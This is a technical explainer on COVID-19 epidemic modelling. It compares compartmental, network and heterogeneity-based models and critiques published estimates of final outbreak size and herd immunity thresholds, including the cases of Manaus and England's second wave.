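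Deterministic models are least reliable when strict measures have brought cases close to zero. The number of infectious people in these models never reaches zero, so the epidemic always returns if restrictions end while enough people are susceptible. In a stochastic model, the last few chains of transmission may die out instead. With an R0 of 2.5 and a k of 0.1, lifting all restrictions when five people have just been infected gives a 47% chance that the virus disappears without further action, but with 50 people the chance is 0.05%.

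## How contact networks change an outbreak

Compartmental models assume that people mix at random. Each contact is with someone new from the whole population or an age group, so an infectious person does not run out of people to infect until many people are immune. But most people spend their days with the same family, friends and colleagues, and a contact network can represent these repeated contacts.

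Repeated contact with the same people is enough to slow an epidemic. Suppose an infectious person regularly meets eight people, passes the virus to each of them at a rate of λ (lambda) a day, and stops being infectious at a rate of γ (gamma) a day. An SIR model calculates the number of people they infect as eight times λ/γ, which is eight if λ and γ are equal. But nobody can infect the same contact twice. On a network, the chance of infecting a given contact before recovering is λ/(λ + γ), or one half, so the person infects four people on average.

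Later cases infect even fewer people, because one of their contacts gave them the virus and is no longer susceptible. People's contacts also tend to know each other, which network researchers call clustering. If two flatmates catch the virus at a party, only one of them can infect the third flatmate at home.

Hubs, people with far more contacts than average, have the opposite effect, at least at first.

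### Why infection reaches well-connected people first

A person's degree is the number of links they have, and the degree distribution is the share of people with each degree. Infection travels along links, and a link is seven times as likely to lead to a person with 35 links as to a person with five. For the same reason, your friends have more friends than you do on average, which network researchers call the friendship paradox.

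Allard, Moore and colleagues (2020), in *The role of directionality, heterogeneity and correlations in epidemic risk and spread*, show how this changes the reproduction number. Let ⟨j⟩ be the average degree, ⟨j²⟩ the average of the squared degree, and T the probability that a link transmits the virus. If the first case is a random member of the population, they infect T·⟨j⟩ people on average. The next cases infect

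R = T·(⟨j²⟩/⟨j⟩ − 1).

The ratio ⟨j²⟩/⟨j⟩ is the average number of contacts that a person at the end of a link has. Subtracting 1 leaves out the contact who infected that person. The table uses T = 0.3125, which gives an R0 of 2.5 when people have eight contacts on average.

| Contacts | Average degree | Average degree at the end of a link | Infected by the first case | Infected by each of the next cases |
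|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has 8 | 8 | 8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 90% have 5 and 10% have 35 | 8 | 18.1 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| 90% have 5 and 10% have 10 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

The first two populations have the same average number of contacts, but the virus spreads more than twice as fast in the one with hubs. If a limit on gatherings cut the hubs from 35 contacts to 10, as in the last two rows, the average number of contacts would fall by only 31%, but early transmission would fall by 71%. A compartmental model that represented the limit as a 31% cut in contacts would greatly underestimate the limit's effect.

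Networks also let modellers distinguish measures that remove contacts, such as quarantine, from measures that make each contact safer, such as masks. *Analysis of non pharmaceutical interventions with SIR epidemic models* (2026) compares the two on a network because both lower the transmission rate, β, in a standard SIR model.

### The same disease on four networks

*Heterogeneity matters* (Großmann, Backenköhler and Wolf, 2021) tested how much the contact network affects an outbreak by running a compartmental model of COVID-19 on several different networks. The preprint was titled *Why ODE models for COVID-19 fail*, referring to the ordinary differential equations (ODEs) used in deterministic compartmental models.

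The model had six states: susceptible, exposed, three stages of illness, and removed. Each network had 1,000 people, and the model ran 1,000 times on each, starting with three infected people. The clinical parameters were always the same. People had about eight contacts on average, except on the complete graph, where everyone was linked to everyone else. The transmission rate was set to give an R0 of about 2.5.

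| Network | Who has links to whom | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | Everyone to everyone | Nearly the same as the differential equations |
| Power law | A few hubs have very many links, and everyone has at least two | A very early peak and a small final size |
| Household | Three links within a household of four and about five outside it | A lower and later peak |
| Watts–Strogatz | Everyone has eight links, mostly to near neighbours on a ring, with 5% moved at random | The lowest and latest peak |

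On the power-law network, R jumped from 2.5 to about 12 on the first day. At this transmission rate, an R of 12 means that the people who caught the virus first had nearly 40 other contacts on average. Once these highly connected people, or hubs, were immune, most of the remaining people had few contacts, so the virus could not keep spreading. The hubs made the epidemic faster and smaller. On most days, the 20% of cases who infected the most people caused more than 80% of new infections.

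Großmann and colleagues then kept the networks but let people differ in how infectious they were, drawing each person's transmission rate from an exponential distribution with the same mean as before. The epidemics usually became smaller, and on the Watts–Strogatz network they died out almost at once. Results also varied more from run to run. But the variation in infectiousness did not produce the early surge that hubs caused. A hub is likely to catch the virus early and pass it to many people, whereas a very infectious person with an average number of contacts has only an average chance of catching it early.

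This second experiment varied people's transmission rates around a fixed mean, which lowered R0. A person can infect each contact only once, so doubling their transmission rate does not double the number of people they infect. R0 fell to about 2.0 on the Watts–Strogatz network but hardly changed on the complete graph. The reported epidemic sizes are averages over all runs, including those in which the virus died out early. The smaller epidemics therefore came partly from a lower R0 and partly from more frequent extinction, and the experiment does not show that a large outbreak would infect fewer people if R0 stayed the same.

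The preprint's title is stronger than the study can support. Großmann and colleagues used artificial networks, did not compare their results with real outbreaks, and wrote that they were interested only in qualitative results. They also gave every network the same R0 for a randomly chosen first case, although the epidemics then grew at very different speeds. In practice, modellers usually estimate R0 from the growth of cases, so ignoring the network can make a projection too high or too low. On the power-law network, they would have estimated an R0 far above 2.5, and their compartmental model would have badly overestimated the final size. On the Watts–Strogatz network, their estimate would have been low, and the model might have underestimated the final size.

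### Why total cases rose in straight lines

The shape of the epidemic curves seemed to be some of the best evidence that compartmental models had missed something. Thurner, Klimek and Hanel (2020), in *A network-based explanation of why most COVID-19 infection curves are linear*, looked at total confirmed cases up to 8 May 2020. After a short exponential phase, the totals had risen in nearly straight lines for weeks in the United States, the United Kingdom, Sweden, Finland, Poland, Indonesia and a Canadian province.

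A straight line means the number of new cases is the same every day. In an SIR model this requires R to stay almost exactly at 1, and Thurner and colleagues thought it very unlikely that so many countries with such different policies had all reached that value by chance. They rejected a shortage of tests as an explanation because most European countries had enough tests by then.

They instead used a small-world network, in which most links are local but a few connect distant groups. They arranged people in a circle, linked them to their nearest neighbours, and then moved a fraction ε of the links to people chosen at random. Each infected person stayed infectious for d days and had a probability r of infecting each susceptible contact each day.

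In one example with 1,000 people, r was 0.1 and d was 6. When people had eight contacts on average, total cases followed the familiar S-shaped curve and 98% of people caught the virus, much as in an SIR model. With three contacts, total cases rose almost in a straight line and stopped at about 17%, whereas the SIR model gave about 77%. Thurner and colleagues concluded that there is a critical average degree,

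Dc ≈ 1 + 2/(r·d·(1 + ε)),

below which growth is linear and above which it is S-shaped. For a well-mixed population, the corresponding threshold is 1/(r·d).

To apply this to real countries, they assumed that people infect 19% of their contacts, a figure from household studies, over a 14-day infectious period. That gives r = 0.0149. With 30% of links outside the local group, the critical degree in their simulations was 7.2. They assumed that people normally have about five contacts, based on European household sizes and a guess that people meet three or four others a day at work and in their free time. For Austria's lockdown they used 2.5 contacts and no distant links. The simulated curves started in early April and resembled the reported ones for Austria and the United States.

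Kuśmierz and Toyoizumi (2021), in *Infection curves on small-world networks*, found a mistake in this argument. Thurner and colleagues had identified linear growth by checking whether the standard deviation of daily cases was close to zero. That happens when daily cases are constant, but also when an outbreak is dying out and there are hardly any cases. Kuśmierz and Toyoizumi simulated the model 1,000 times for each setting and found that R0 was below 1 whenever the average degree was below the critical value. Outbreaks lasted a long time only very close to that value. Slightly below it, they faded away, as they do in an SIR model when R0 is below 1.

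In *Reply to Kuśmierz and Toyoizumi*, Thurner, Klimek and Hanel (2021) agreed that growth is linear only when R is close to 1 and said they had never meant anything else. Yet their original article described a critical degree "below which linear infection curves must occur".

In the model, someone who has five contacts and infects 19% of them infects 0.95 people. The chosen inputs therefore set R just below 1, and the model gave a nearly straight line over the simulated month because an epidemic with such an R shrinks slowly. The five contacts were also meant to represent normal life, but with those inputs the model could not have produced the exponential growth that the United States had in March. Something else must have kept R near 1 in so many countries. One possible explanation is that people became more careful when deaths rose and less careful when deaths fell.

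One of their findings, that clustering raises the threshold for an epidemic, still holds. With their inputs, the virus needs 4.8 contacts per person to spread in a well-mixed population, but 7.2 in the small-world network. A compartmental model based on the same contact data could therefore predict a growing epidemic in a clustered population that would not have one.

Networks can also produce slow growth when R starts well above 1, if people have almost no distant contacts. On a ring where everyone meets only their neighbours, the virus can spread only at the two edges of the infected stretch, so new cases stay roughly constant however contagious it is. On a flat map, the edge of the infected area lengthens as the virus spreads, and total cases rise roughly with the square of time. *Degree-dependent and distance-dependent contact rates* (2026) analyses how growth can change from faster than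 exponential to polynomial, depending on how contact rates vary with people's degree and the distance between them. A lack of distant contacts is a more promising network explanation for slow growth than a critical degree, but it requires far fewer non-local links than the 30% that Thurner and colleagues assumed.

### Calculating the final size from the links

Hébert-Dufresne, Althouse and colleagues (2020) used network theory in *Beyond R0* to argue that the classical final-size equation overestimates the size of real outbreaks because it ignores how much people differ in the number of others they infect. This equation gives the 88% in the no-action calculation for Britain.

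Their method counts only the links that would transmit the virus if one of the two people had it. If p_j is the share of people with j such links, the degree distribution can be written as a single function, called a probability generating function:

G0(x) = p_0 + p_1·x + p_2·x² + p_3·x³ + …

Suppose each link independently leads nowhere with probability x. For a person with three links, the probability that all of them lead nowhere is x³. G0(x) is the probability that all of a person's links lead nowhere, averaged over the population.

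A person at the end of a link has more links than average. To allow for that, we multiply each share by the number of links, leave out the link that led to the person, and divide by the average degree:

G1(x) = (p_1 + 2·p_2·x + 3·p_3·x² + …)/⟨j⟩.

Now let u be the probability that a link does not lead to the large connected group of people through which an epidemic can spread. This is true only if none of the other links of the person at its end lead there either, so

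u = G1(u).

Someone chosen at random is outside the large group if all their links lead elsewhere, which has probability G0(u). An epidemic infects everyone in the group, so its final size is

1 − G0(u).

In a population where 40% of people have no transmitting links, 30% have one and 30% have three, the average is 1.2 links, so G1(x) = 0.25 + 0.75·x². Solving u = 0.25 + 0.75·u² gives u = 1/3. Then G0(1/3) = 0.4 + 0.3/3 + 0.3/27 ≈ 0.51, so an epidemic infects 49% of the population. R0 is the slope of G1 at x = 1, which is 1.5. For that R0, the classical equation gives 58% infected.

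Contact tracing can show how many people each case infects, which determines G1, but not how many people have no transmitting links, because the virus never reaches them. If half the people in the example had one link and the other half had three, G1, R0 and u would be unchanged, but the epidemic would infect 81% of people. To fill this gap, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues had to assume that the first case does not infect more people on average than later cases do.

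They described secondary infections with the negative binomial distribution, for which

G1(x) = (1 + R0(1 − x)/k)^(−k).

They then compared their method with the classical equation on six outbreaks. The table shows both results for each outbreak, using their central estimates of R0 and k.

| Outbreak | R0 | k | Classical final size | Network final size | Reported share infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
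| MERS, 2013 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SARS, 2003 | 1.63 | 0.16 | 66% | 14% | 0–15% |
| Smallpox, Europe, 1958–1973 | 3.19 | 0.37 | 95% | 53% | 55% |
| Influenza, Baltimore, 1918 | 1.77 | 0.94 | 72% | 55% | 40% |
| Influenza, Italy, 2009 | 1.32 | 8.09 | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| COVID-19, 2020 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 89% | 16% | 13–16%, and 86% on a fishing vessel |

The classical equation overestimates every outbreak except MERS, where R0 was below 1 and neither method predicts an epidemic. The network figures are usually much closer. Under the network method, a disease with a lower R0 can cause a larger outbreak if it spreads more evenly, as influenza did in 2009 compared with SARS.

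This evidence is weaker than it appears. Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates of R0, k and the share infected often came from different populations. The 15% for SARS comes from antibody tests on people who handled wild animals, some of whom may have caught the virus from animals. The low figures for COVID-19 come from a German municipality, women giving birth at two hospitals, and a school. The municipality and hospital surveys took place in spring 2020, when restrictions had already reduced contacts, so the low shares they found may mean that reduced contact had stopped the outbreak before it ran out of people to infect.

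Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues nevertheless took the figures as a sign that a single established chain of COVID-19 transmission ends after infecting about 15% of the population. According to the Imperial analysis of England, 22% of Londoners had already been infected by December 2020, despite two lockdowns.

The fishing vessel and the school had about the same number of people, but 85.6% caught the virus on the vessel and only 13.7% in the school. Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues attribute this difference to mixing, which was dense and even on the vessel but followed classes and age groups in the school. That is plausible, but the difference may also arise because a school can close when cases appear, while a crew at sea can't leave the vessel.

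### People who spread the virus and people who catch it

The more serious problem is that the method uses roughly the chance that a single introduction causes an epidemic as the share of people the epidemic infects. The equation u = G1(u) is also the equation for extinction, so u is exactly the probability that an outbreak started by one person dies out. With an R0 of 2.5 and a k of 0.1, u is 0.86.

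This is correct if every link works in both directions, so that anyone you would infect would also infect you. Someone who would infect 20 people could then catch the virus from any of those 20, so people who infect many others are also very easy to infect. That makes sense for a waiter in a crowded bar, but not for someone who sheds an unusually large amount of virus and has an ordinary number of contacts.

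In the same year, Allard and the other *Beyond R0* researchers, joined by Cristopher Moore, set out what happens without this assumption. They give each person a risk, the number of people who would infect them, and a spread, the number of people they would infect. Whether someone escapes infection depends on their risk, not their spread. If everyone is equally easy to infect, risk follows a Poisson distribution with mean R0, as in the derivation of the classical equation. The final size is therefore the classical one, however unevenly people spread the virus.

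Miller (2007) had already proved a more general version in *Predicting the size and probability of epidemics in a population*. If the average chance of transmission stays the same, differences in infectiousness make an epidemic less likely but do not change its size, while differences in susceptibility make it smaller but no less likely. Miller confirmed the first result on a network of 100,000 people with an average of four contacts each. Across five patterns of recovery times, the share of people infected stayed the same, but how often an epidemic occurred changed.

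The two assumptions lead to very different death tolls. The table uses an R0 of 2.5, an IFR of 0.9% and a population of 66 million. In the last two rows, k is 0.1.

| Assumption | Chance that one introduction causes an epidemic | Share infected if it does | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is alike | 89% | 89% | 530,000 |
| Only infectiousness varies | 14% | 89% | 530,000 |
| People who infect more are equally more likely to catch it | 16% | 16% | 96,000 |

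Estimates of k describe how many people each case infects but not how easily that person caught the virus, so they cannot be used to determine which of the last two rows is closer to the truth. COVID-19 was probably between the two, since superspreading depends on both crowded settings and individual infectiousness. Allard and colleagues found that, for a given R0, the epidemic is smaller when people's risk of infection is more strongly correlated with how much they spread the virus.

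This also helps explain why CovidSim's projection that 81% of the population would be infected was close to the 88% given by the classical equation, even though CovidSim included households, schools and superspreaders. It assigned some people high infectiousness at random, but this did not make them easier to infect. Dividing a population into age groups also makes little difference. Allard and colleagues showed that the usual age-structured model is a mixture of Poisson distributions, and that with realistic contact patterns its final size was close to the classical one. Critics are therefore right that common ways of adding variety to a model can miss the differences that matter most. But adding chance and superspreading would not have fixed this unless the modeller also knew how much people's risk of infection varied.

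### What network models need

In early 2020 nobody had the data to build a realistic contact network for a whole country. Modelers would have needed the degree distribution, the amount of clustering, the number of long-distance links, and how all of these changed when people started staying at home. A survey that asks people how many others they met yesterday gives only part of this, because it does not show whether those contacts know each other or whether the person will meet them again.

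Without such data, a network model can give a very wide range of death tolls. Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues report a 95% interval for k of 0.04 to 1. With R0 fixed at 2.5, their method gives a final size of 7% when k is 0.04 and 73% when k is 1. In Britain, with an IFR of 0.9%, this would be about 40,000 to 430,000 deaths. Replacing the classical equation with this network model in March 2020 would have lowered the central projection, but the range would have been too wide to settle whether a lockdown was worthwhile.

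Small errors in contact-tracing data can also change the predicted chance of an epidemic. In *Sensitivity analysis of epidemic forecasting and spreading on networks*, Boudreau, Thompson and colleagues (2026) added slight random errors to the distribution of secondary infections and measured how much this prediction changed. When transmission was fairly even, with k above 0.3, the predictions were most sensitive near an R0 of 1, as expected. With k at or below 0.3, they were most sensitive at higher values of R0. Early estimates for COVID-19 combined a k of about 0.1 with an R0 well above 1, so accurate tracing data would have been especially important.

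Researchers have since tried to infer contact networks from epidemic data. *Inferring the effect of interventions on COVID-19 transmission networks* (2021) fitted a small-world network to German data for three periods of 2020, starting before the main restrictions. It left out hubs, on the grounds that restrictions had closed most of the places where people have very many contacts. That may be reasonable for a lockdown, but it makes the model less suitable for predicting what happens when bars and stadiums reopen.

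*Inferring contact network characteristics from epidemic data via compact mean-field models* (2025) presents a more recent method that estimates features of the network and the disease together. The method recovered the network well from simulated epidemics, and the paper also applies it to COVID-19 in Seoul and the 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak in Britain. But the estimates for the network and the disease are correlated, so a fast epidemic may reflect either a more contagious virus or better-connected people. Large compartmental models have the same identifiability problem. The method is also compartmental, but its equations follow links as well as people, so modellers can combine compartments and networks.

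Knowing the groups in a population can improve a forecast even without a full contact network. *Emergence of the reproduction matrix in epidemic forecasting* (2024) compares a forecast that uses a single reproduction number, R, with one that uses separate reproduction numbers for spread within and between groups. The single-R forecast substantially overestimated the peak and the total number of infections, while the group-based forecast was accurate. However, the data came from a simulation with exactly those groups, and a health agency would first have to find out which groups matter.

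If a few people cause most infections, tracing contacts backwards, from a new case to the person who infected them, finds more infections than tracing forwards. Allard and colleagues explain that this person is likely to have infected many others, because someone who infects 20 people is 20 times as likely to be the source of a given case as someone who infects one. With an R0 of 2.5 and a k of 0.1, tracing forwards from a case leads to 2.5 infections on average, while finding the source leads to about 27 others. Backward tracing works whether the source was a hub or unusually infectious, so health officials did not need a map of the contact network to use it.

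## Whether unequal contacts stop an epidemic early

People who are easy to infect tend to catch a virus early. Once they are immune, the people still at risk are harder to infect on average, so R falls faster than it would if everyone were alike. In 2020 some researchers argued that this could end the COVID-19 epidemic after only 10% to 20% of people had caught the virus, far below the classical threshold of 60% for an R0 of 2.5. If they were right, the projection of half a million British deaths was a large overestimate, even if Britain did nothing to slow the virus.

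### How early infections lower R

In *Herd immunity under individual variation and reinfection*, Montalbán, Corder and Gomes (2020) give each person a susceptibility x, with an average of 1. Someone with an x of 2 is twice as likely to catch the virus as someone with an x of 1 in the same situation. If Λ (capital lambda) is the total exposure of an average person so far, a person with susceptibility x has escaped infection with probability exp(−x·Λ). This probability shrinks faster for people with a higher x, so the average susceptibility of people who haven't been infected keeps falling.

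How fast it falls depends on how susceptibility varies. Modellers usually assume a gamma distribution, partly because it keeps its shape as the epidemic removes people and only its average changes. If a share s of the population is still susceptible, the average susceptibility of those people is then s^(CV²), where CV, the coefficient of variation, measures how unequal people are. The reproduction number becomes

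R = R0·s^(1 + CV²).

Differences in contacts have a stronger effect, because a person who meets many others is both more likely to catch the virus and more likely to pass it on. In that case

R = R0·s^(1 + 2·CV²).

If R0 is 2.5 and 10% of people have caught the virus, R has fallen to 2.25 in a uniform population. With a coefficient of variation (CV) of 1, it has fallen to about 2.0 if people differ in susceptibility and to 1.8 if they differ in contacts.

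Setting R to 1 gives the herd immunity thresholds:

- Variable susceptibility: 1 − (1/R0)^(1/(1 + CV²))
- Variable contacts: 1 − (1/R0)^(1/(1 + 2·CV²))

An unchecked epidemic still overshoots the threshold. Averaging exp(−x·Λ) over the gamma distribution gives the share who escape, so the final size z satisfies

1 − z = (1 + CV²·Λ)^(−1/CV²).

For variable susceptibility, Λ at the end of the epidemic is R0·z, as in the classical equation. For variable contacts it is R0·(1 − (1 − z)^(1 + CV²))/(1 + CV²). The table uses an R0 of 2.5.

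| CV | Threshold, susceptibility varies | Threshold, contacts vary | Final size, susceptibility varies | Final size, contacts vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 89% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 46% | 80% | 75% |
| 1 | 37% | 26% | 60% | 48% |
| 2 | 17% | 10% | 29% | 19% |

A CV of 2 means that susceptibility is very uneven. *Heterogeneity in susceptibility dictates the order of epidemiological models* (Rose, Medford and colleagues, 2020) calls this an "80:20" distribution, in which a fifth of the population accounts for about 80% of the total susceptibility. CovidSim gave its simulated people the same CV, but for infectiousness rather than susceptibility, and variation in infectiousness does not make an epidemic smaller.

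The low thresholds apply only to immunity acquired through infection. A programme that vaccinates people at random does not reach the most exposed first, so it still needs to immunise 60% of the population.

Montalbán and colleagues' equations are deterministic, so none of this involves chance. For variable susceptibility, they reduce to the ordinary SEIR model with s^(1 + CV²) in place of s. Accounting for differences between people is therefore a separate correction from accounting for random transmission, and it can lower a projected national death toll far more. *Predicting epidemics and the impact of interventions in heterogeneous settings* (2022), subtitled "Standard SEIR models are too pessimistic", uses stochastic simulations of individuals, but it attributes the pessimism to leaving out differences between people, or people's tendency to mix with others like themselves.

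### Estimates from 43% down to 6%

The best-known moderate estimate of the herd immunity threshold comes from Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020), in *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity*. They divided a population into six age groups, with contact rates from a survey. Within each group, half the people had a normal number of contacts, a quarter had half as many and a quarter had twice as many. They then looked for the strictest restrictions that, if kept until the first epidemic ended, would still leave enough immunity to prevent a second after they were lifted. The threshold is the share of people infected in that first epidemic.

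| Population | Threshold at R0 = 2.0 | R0 = 2.5 | R0 = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 60% | 67% |
| Age groups only | 46% | 56% | 63% |
| Activity levels only | 38% | 46% | 53% |
| Both | 35% | 43% | 49% |

Age made little difference, as in Allard and colleagues' work, but activity mattered more. At the 43% threshold, 78% of the most active teenagers had caught the virus, compared with 15% of the least active people over 60.

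Britton and colleagues chose the activity levels arbitrarily and called the 43% an illustration, not a best estimate. They expected further differences, such as household size and city living, to lower the figure. They also simulated restrictions that ended on 30 June whether or not the epidemic was over. The most severe restrictions led to a large second wave, and more people caught the virus in total than under moderate restrictions.

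Aguas, Corder and colleagues, including Gabriela Gomes, a mathematician at the University of Strathclyde, reported much lower figures in *Herd immunity thresholds for SARS-CoV-2 estimated from unfolding epidemics*, a preprint from summer 2020. They fitted models with gamma-distributed variation to daily cases in four countries.

| Country | CV of susceptibility | CV of contacts | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
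| England | 1.9 | 1.6 | 20–21% |
| Spain | 3.2 | 2.7 | 11–12% |
| Belgium | 3.9 | 2.9 | 10–11% |
| Portugal | 4.3 | 4.0 | 6–7% |

The difference from Britton and colleagues comes almost entirely from the CV, which reflects how unequal each group assumed people to be. Britton and colleagues' three activity levels have a CV of about 0.48. Putting that into the gamma formula for contacts gives a threshold of 46%, the same as their model with activity levels only, so the two groups' mathematics agrees.

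Britton and colleagues assumed a value for the coefficient of variation (CV). Gomes told Agência FAPESP, a Brazilian research funder's news service, that her group had instead calculated it from the epidemic curves of countries where the epidemic was well advanced. This method captures every kind of variation, including kinds that nobody can measure directly, but it works only if the model correctly represents everything else that affected the curves.

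*COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink*, a critique of lockdowns, cited both the 43% and the 10–20% estimates as evidence that the classical herd immunity threshold was too high.

### Why the first wave could not settle it

Infections fell in spring 2020 after people had sharply reduced their contacts. Immunity among the most exposed people would have slowed infections in much the same way, so it is hard to tell the two effects apart from the decline alone. Rose and colleagues point out that the early data cannot separate them either, because models with and without variation between people predict the same growth while nearly everyone is still susceptible.

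Neipel, Bauermann and colleagues (2020), in *Power-Law Population Heterogeneity Governs Epidemic Waves*, showed that Germany's reported cases and deaths were consistent with either a uniform population in which restrictions had cut transmission, or a wave that had ended by itself with restrictions playing a minor part. The second explanation required the coefficient of variation (CV) of susceptibility to be above about 2.2. In their example of a very unequal population, with a CV of about 3.2 and an R0 of 2.5, the herd immunity threshold is 8% and an unchecked epidemic infects 14% of people.

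Evidence other than the epidemic curve counts heavily against the second explanation. Neipel and colleagues' fit for a self-limited wave used a CV of about 4.5 and implied an IFR of 0.13%, a seventh of the 0.9% in Report 9. At the higher IFR, the same number of deaths would mean a seventh as many infections. The CV would have to be about 12 for the wave to have ended by itself after so few infections, which is hard to believe.

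Gomes's group later tested how far its own method depended on assumptions about behaviour. Gomes, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Individual variation in susceptibility or exposure to SARS-CoV-2*, fitted deaths in England and Scotland up to 1 July 2020 in two ways:

- If transmission stayed at its lockdown level until July, the threshold was about 34%, with a 95% interval of 25% to 57%.
- If transmission began to recover after lockdown, at a pace that would return it to normal in 120 days, the threshold was about 15%, with an interval of 12% to 17%.

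In the second case contacts rise while deaths keep falling, so the model can fit the fall only through immunity, which requires a higher CV. The 2020 preprint assumed the same 120-day return to normal. It also tested 150 and 180 days, which made little difference, but it did not test leaving contacts low. The lowest thresholds therefore came partly from an assumption about how quickly people's contacts returned to normal.

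Even if behaviour is known, a further ambiguity remains. Carlsson, Wittsten and Söderberg-Nauclér (2023), in *A note on variable susceptibility, the herd-immunity threshold and modeling of infectious diseases*, show that variation in susceptibility between people has the same effect in a model as making a fixed share of the population immune from the start. They consider this variation almost impossible to measure.

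### How the estimates changed

With a longer series of deaths, up to 1 February 2021, Gomes and colleagues estimated thresholds of 25–27% for England, up from about 20%, and 26–29% for Scotland. The CV was about 1.5 if only susceptibility varied and 1.1 if only contacts did. These thresholds were for the original virus, and the group put England's at 36–40% for the more contagious delta variant. The method did worse in Portugal, the country with the lowest threshold in 2020. The same group later found that deaths in the first wave there were compatible with thresholds from 3% to 69%.

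Gomes and colleagues' strongest evidence is that their models with variation fitted British deaths far better than a uniform model. On a standard score that penalises extra parameters, the gap was about 4,400 points, where a gap of ten is usually considered decisive. But every version of the model used a simplified curve to represent changes in behaviour, season and the virus. A uniform model may fit badly because that curve is wrong, and adding a CV gives the model another way to fit the data. When they based the curve on an index of government restrictions instead, the gap shrank to about 850 points. The scoring also treated daily deaths as independent random events, so small misfits affected the score greatly. Gomes and colleagues warn that their narrow intervals may suggest too much confidence.

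### Whether the same people stay exposed

The formulas assume that a person who has many contacts in March still has many in December. Alexei Tkachenko, Sergei Maslov and colleagues argued in 2021 that much of the variation is temporary. Someone may go to several weddings in one month and hardly leave home in the next. A fast wave infects the people who happen to be most active at the time, and R falls below 1 well before the population reaches its long-term threshold. The researchers called this transient collective immunity. It fades as other people become more active, and a new wave can then start. They thought New York City had reached this state after its first wave but had probably not reached lasting herd immunity.

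Contact surveys give some support to this argument. Gomes and colleagues collected 20 sets of survey data and found CVs between 0.7 and 1.5, with an average of 0.9, which looks close to their fitted value of 1.1. However, most of the surveys covered a single day, so they mix lasting differences between people with day-to-day variation. In a Belgian survey that covered two days for each person, the CV was 1.4 for one day and 1.6 for the other, but about 1.1 for the two-day average.

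Averaging over more days would lower the CV further. If a person's contacts vary independently from day to day around a personal average, the Belgian figures imply a CV of very roughly 0.4 to 0.7 for those averages. The formula for contacts then gives a threshold of 37% to 50% at an R0 of 2.5, close to Britton and colleagues' illustration. The calculation probably understates lasting differences, because one of the two days fell on a weekend, when people with busy jobs may see nobody from work. It also leaves out differences in biological susceptibility.

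Gomes and colleagues reply that they get similar thresholds from one wave and from two, which would be surprising if the effect faded between waves. But their first-wave estimates ranged from 15% to 34% depending on the assumption about behaviour, so almost any two-wave estimate would have looked similar.

### Second waves and Manaus

Aguas and colleagues expected all four countries to reach their thresholds between July and October 2020 and the epidemic to be "mostly resolved by the end of 2020". All four had serious second waves that autumn and winter. In England, deaths peaked at just over 1,200 a day in January 2021. The Imperial group estimated that 22% of Londoners had caught the virus by early December. That was slightly more than the preprint's threshold for England, yet infections in London rose steeply over the next month.

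The more contagious alpha variant caused part of that rise, and winter probably contributed. But according to Gomes and colleagues' later figures, alpha raised England's threshold by only about five percentage points. If the threshold for the original virus had been near 20%, a wave of that size would have been unlikely, and the 6–7% figure for Portugal is even harder to defend.

Manaus, Brazil, provides the strongest evidence against the lowest estimates. Lewis Buss, Ester Sabino and colleagues tested stored samples from blood donors and estimated that 76% of the city's population had caught the virus by October 2020. Blood donors are not a random sample, and the estimate includes a large correction for people whose antibodies had faded, so the true share may have been lower. Another severe wave hit the city in January 2021, but it is ambiguous evidence because it involved the gamma variant,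 which spread more easily and could partly evade existing immunity.

The size of the first wave is more informative. The final-size equation shows what R0 the virus would need to infect a given share of a population in which only susceptibility varies:

| Share infected | CV = 0 | CV = 1 | CV = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| 76% | 1.9 | 4.2 | 99 |

With a CV of 2, an infection rate of 76% is practically impossible, and even 50% would require an R0 far above most estimates for the original virus. A CV of 1 is compatible with 50% and barely compatible with 76%. Manaus is a crowded city where many people could not stay at home, and contacts may be more unequal elsewhere. Still, variation cannot generally stop COVID-19 at 10% to 20% of the population when several times that share caught it in Manaus.

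### When immune people are next to each other

The gamma formulas also assume that people meet at random, even if some meet more people than others. In *Strength and weakness of disease-induced herd immunity in networks*, Hiraoka, Ghadiri and colleagues (2023) show that when contacts are fixed, immune people are clustered together, because the virus spreads from one contact to the next. Many of an immune person's contacts are therefore also immune and need no protection. Susceptible people elsewhere remain connected to one another, so a new outbreak can spread among them.

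Hiraoka and colleagues simulated epidemics on networks of 10,000 people with an average of six contacts each. After each epidemic, they removed the immune people from the network and measured the largest connected group of susceptible people left, which is the most that a later, more contagious variant could infect from a single introduction. They compared this group with the largest one left after immunising the same number of people at random.

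| Network | Protection from past infection compared with random immunisation |
|---|---|
| Everyone has six contacts, linked at random | Weaker |
| Contacts vary moderately, following a Poisson distribution | Equal |
| Contacts vary more, with a CV of about 0.7 | Stronger |
| Contacts are mostly with people nearby | Bunching has a larger effect and can make protection weaker |

To separate the effect of who becomes immune from the effect of where they are in the network, Hiraoka and colleagues also immunised people with the same numbers of contacts as those infected, but at random places in the network. This protected the population better than real infection did. Models that count only who becomes immune, and ignore where those people are, therefore overstate how much infection protects the population. They also found that a population can look completely protected in a model with random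 mixing but still be vulnerable to a new outbreak when modelled as a network.

Aguas and colleagues tested one kind of non-random mixing, in which sociable people mostly meet other sociable people, and found that it hardly changed their thresholds. But people in that model still had no fixed contacts, so immunity could not cluster. Hiraoka and colleagues used the opposite extreme, networks in which nobody ever meets anyone new. Real populations are somewhere in between, so the gamma thresholds are probably too low for a given CV, by an amount that nobody has measured well.

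### How much lower the death projections could have been

For a population of 66 million with an R0 of 2.5 and an IFR of 0.9%, the final sizes above give the following deaths in an unchecked epidemic:

| CV | Susceptibility varies | Contacts vary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 530,000 | 530,000 |
| 0.5 | 480,000 | 440,000 |
| 1 | 360,000 | 280,000 |
| 2 | 170,000 | 110,000 |

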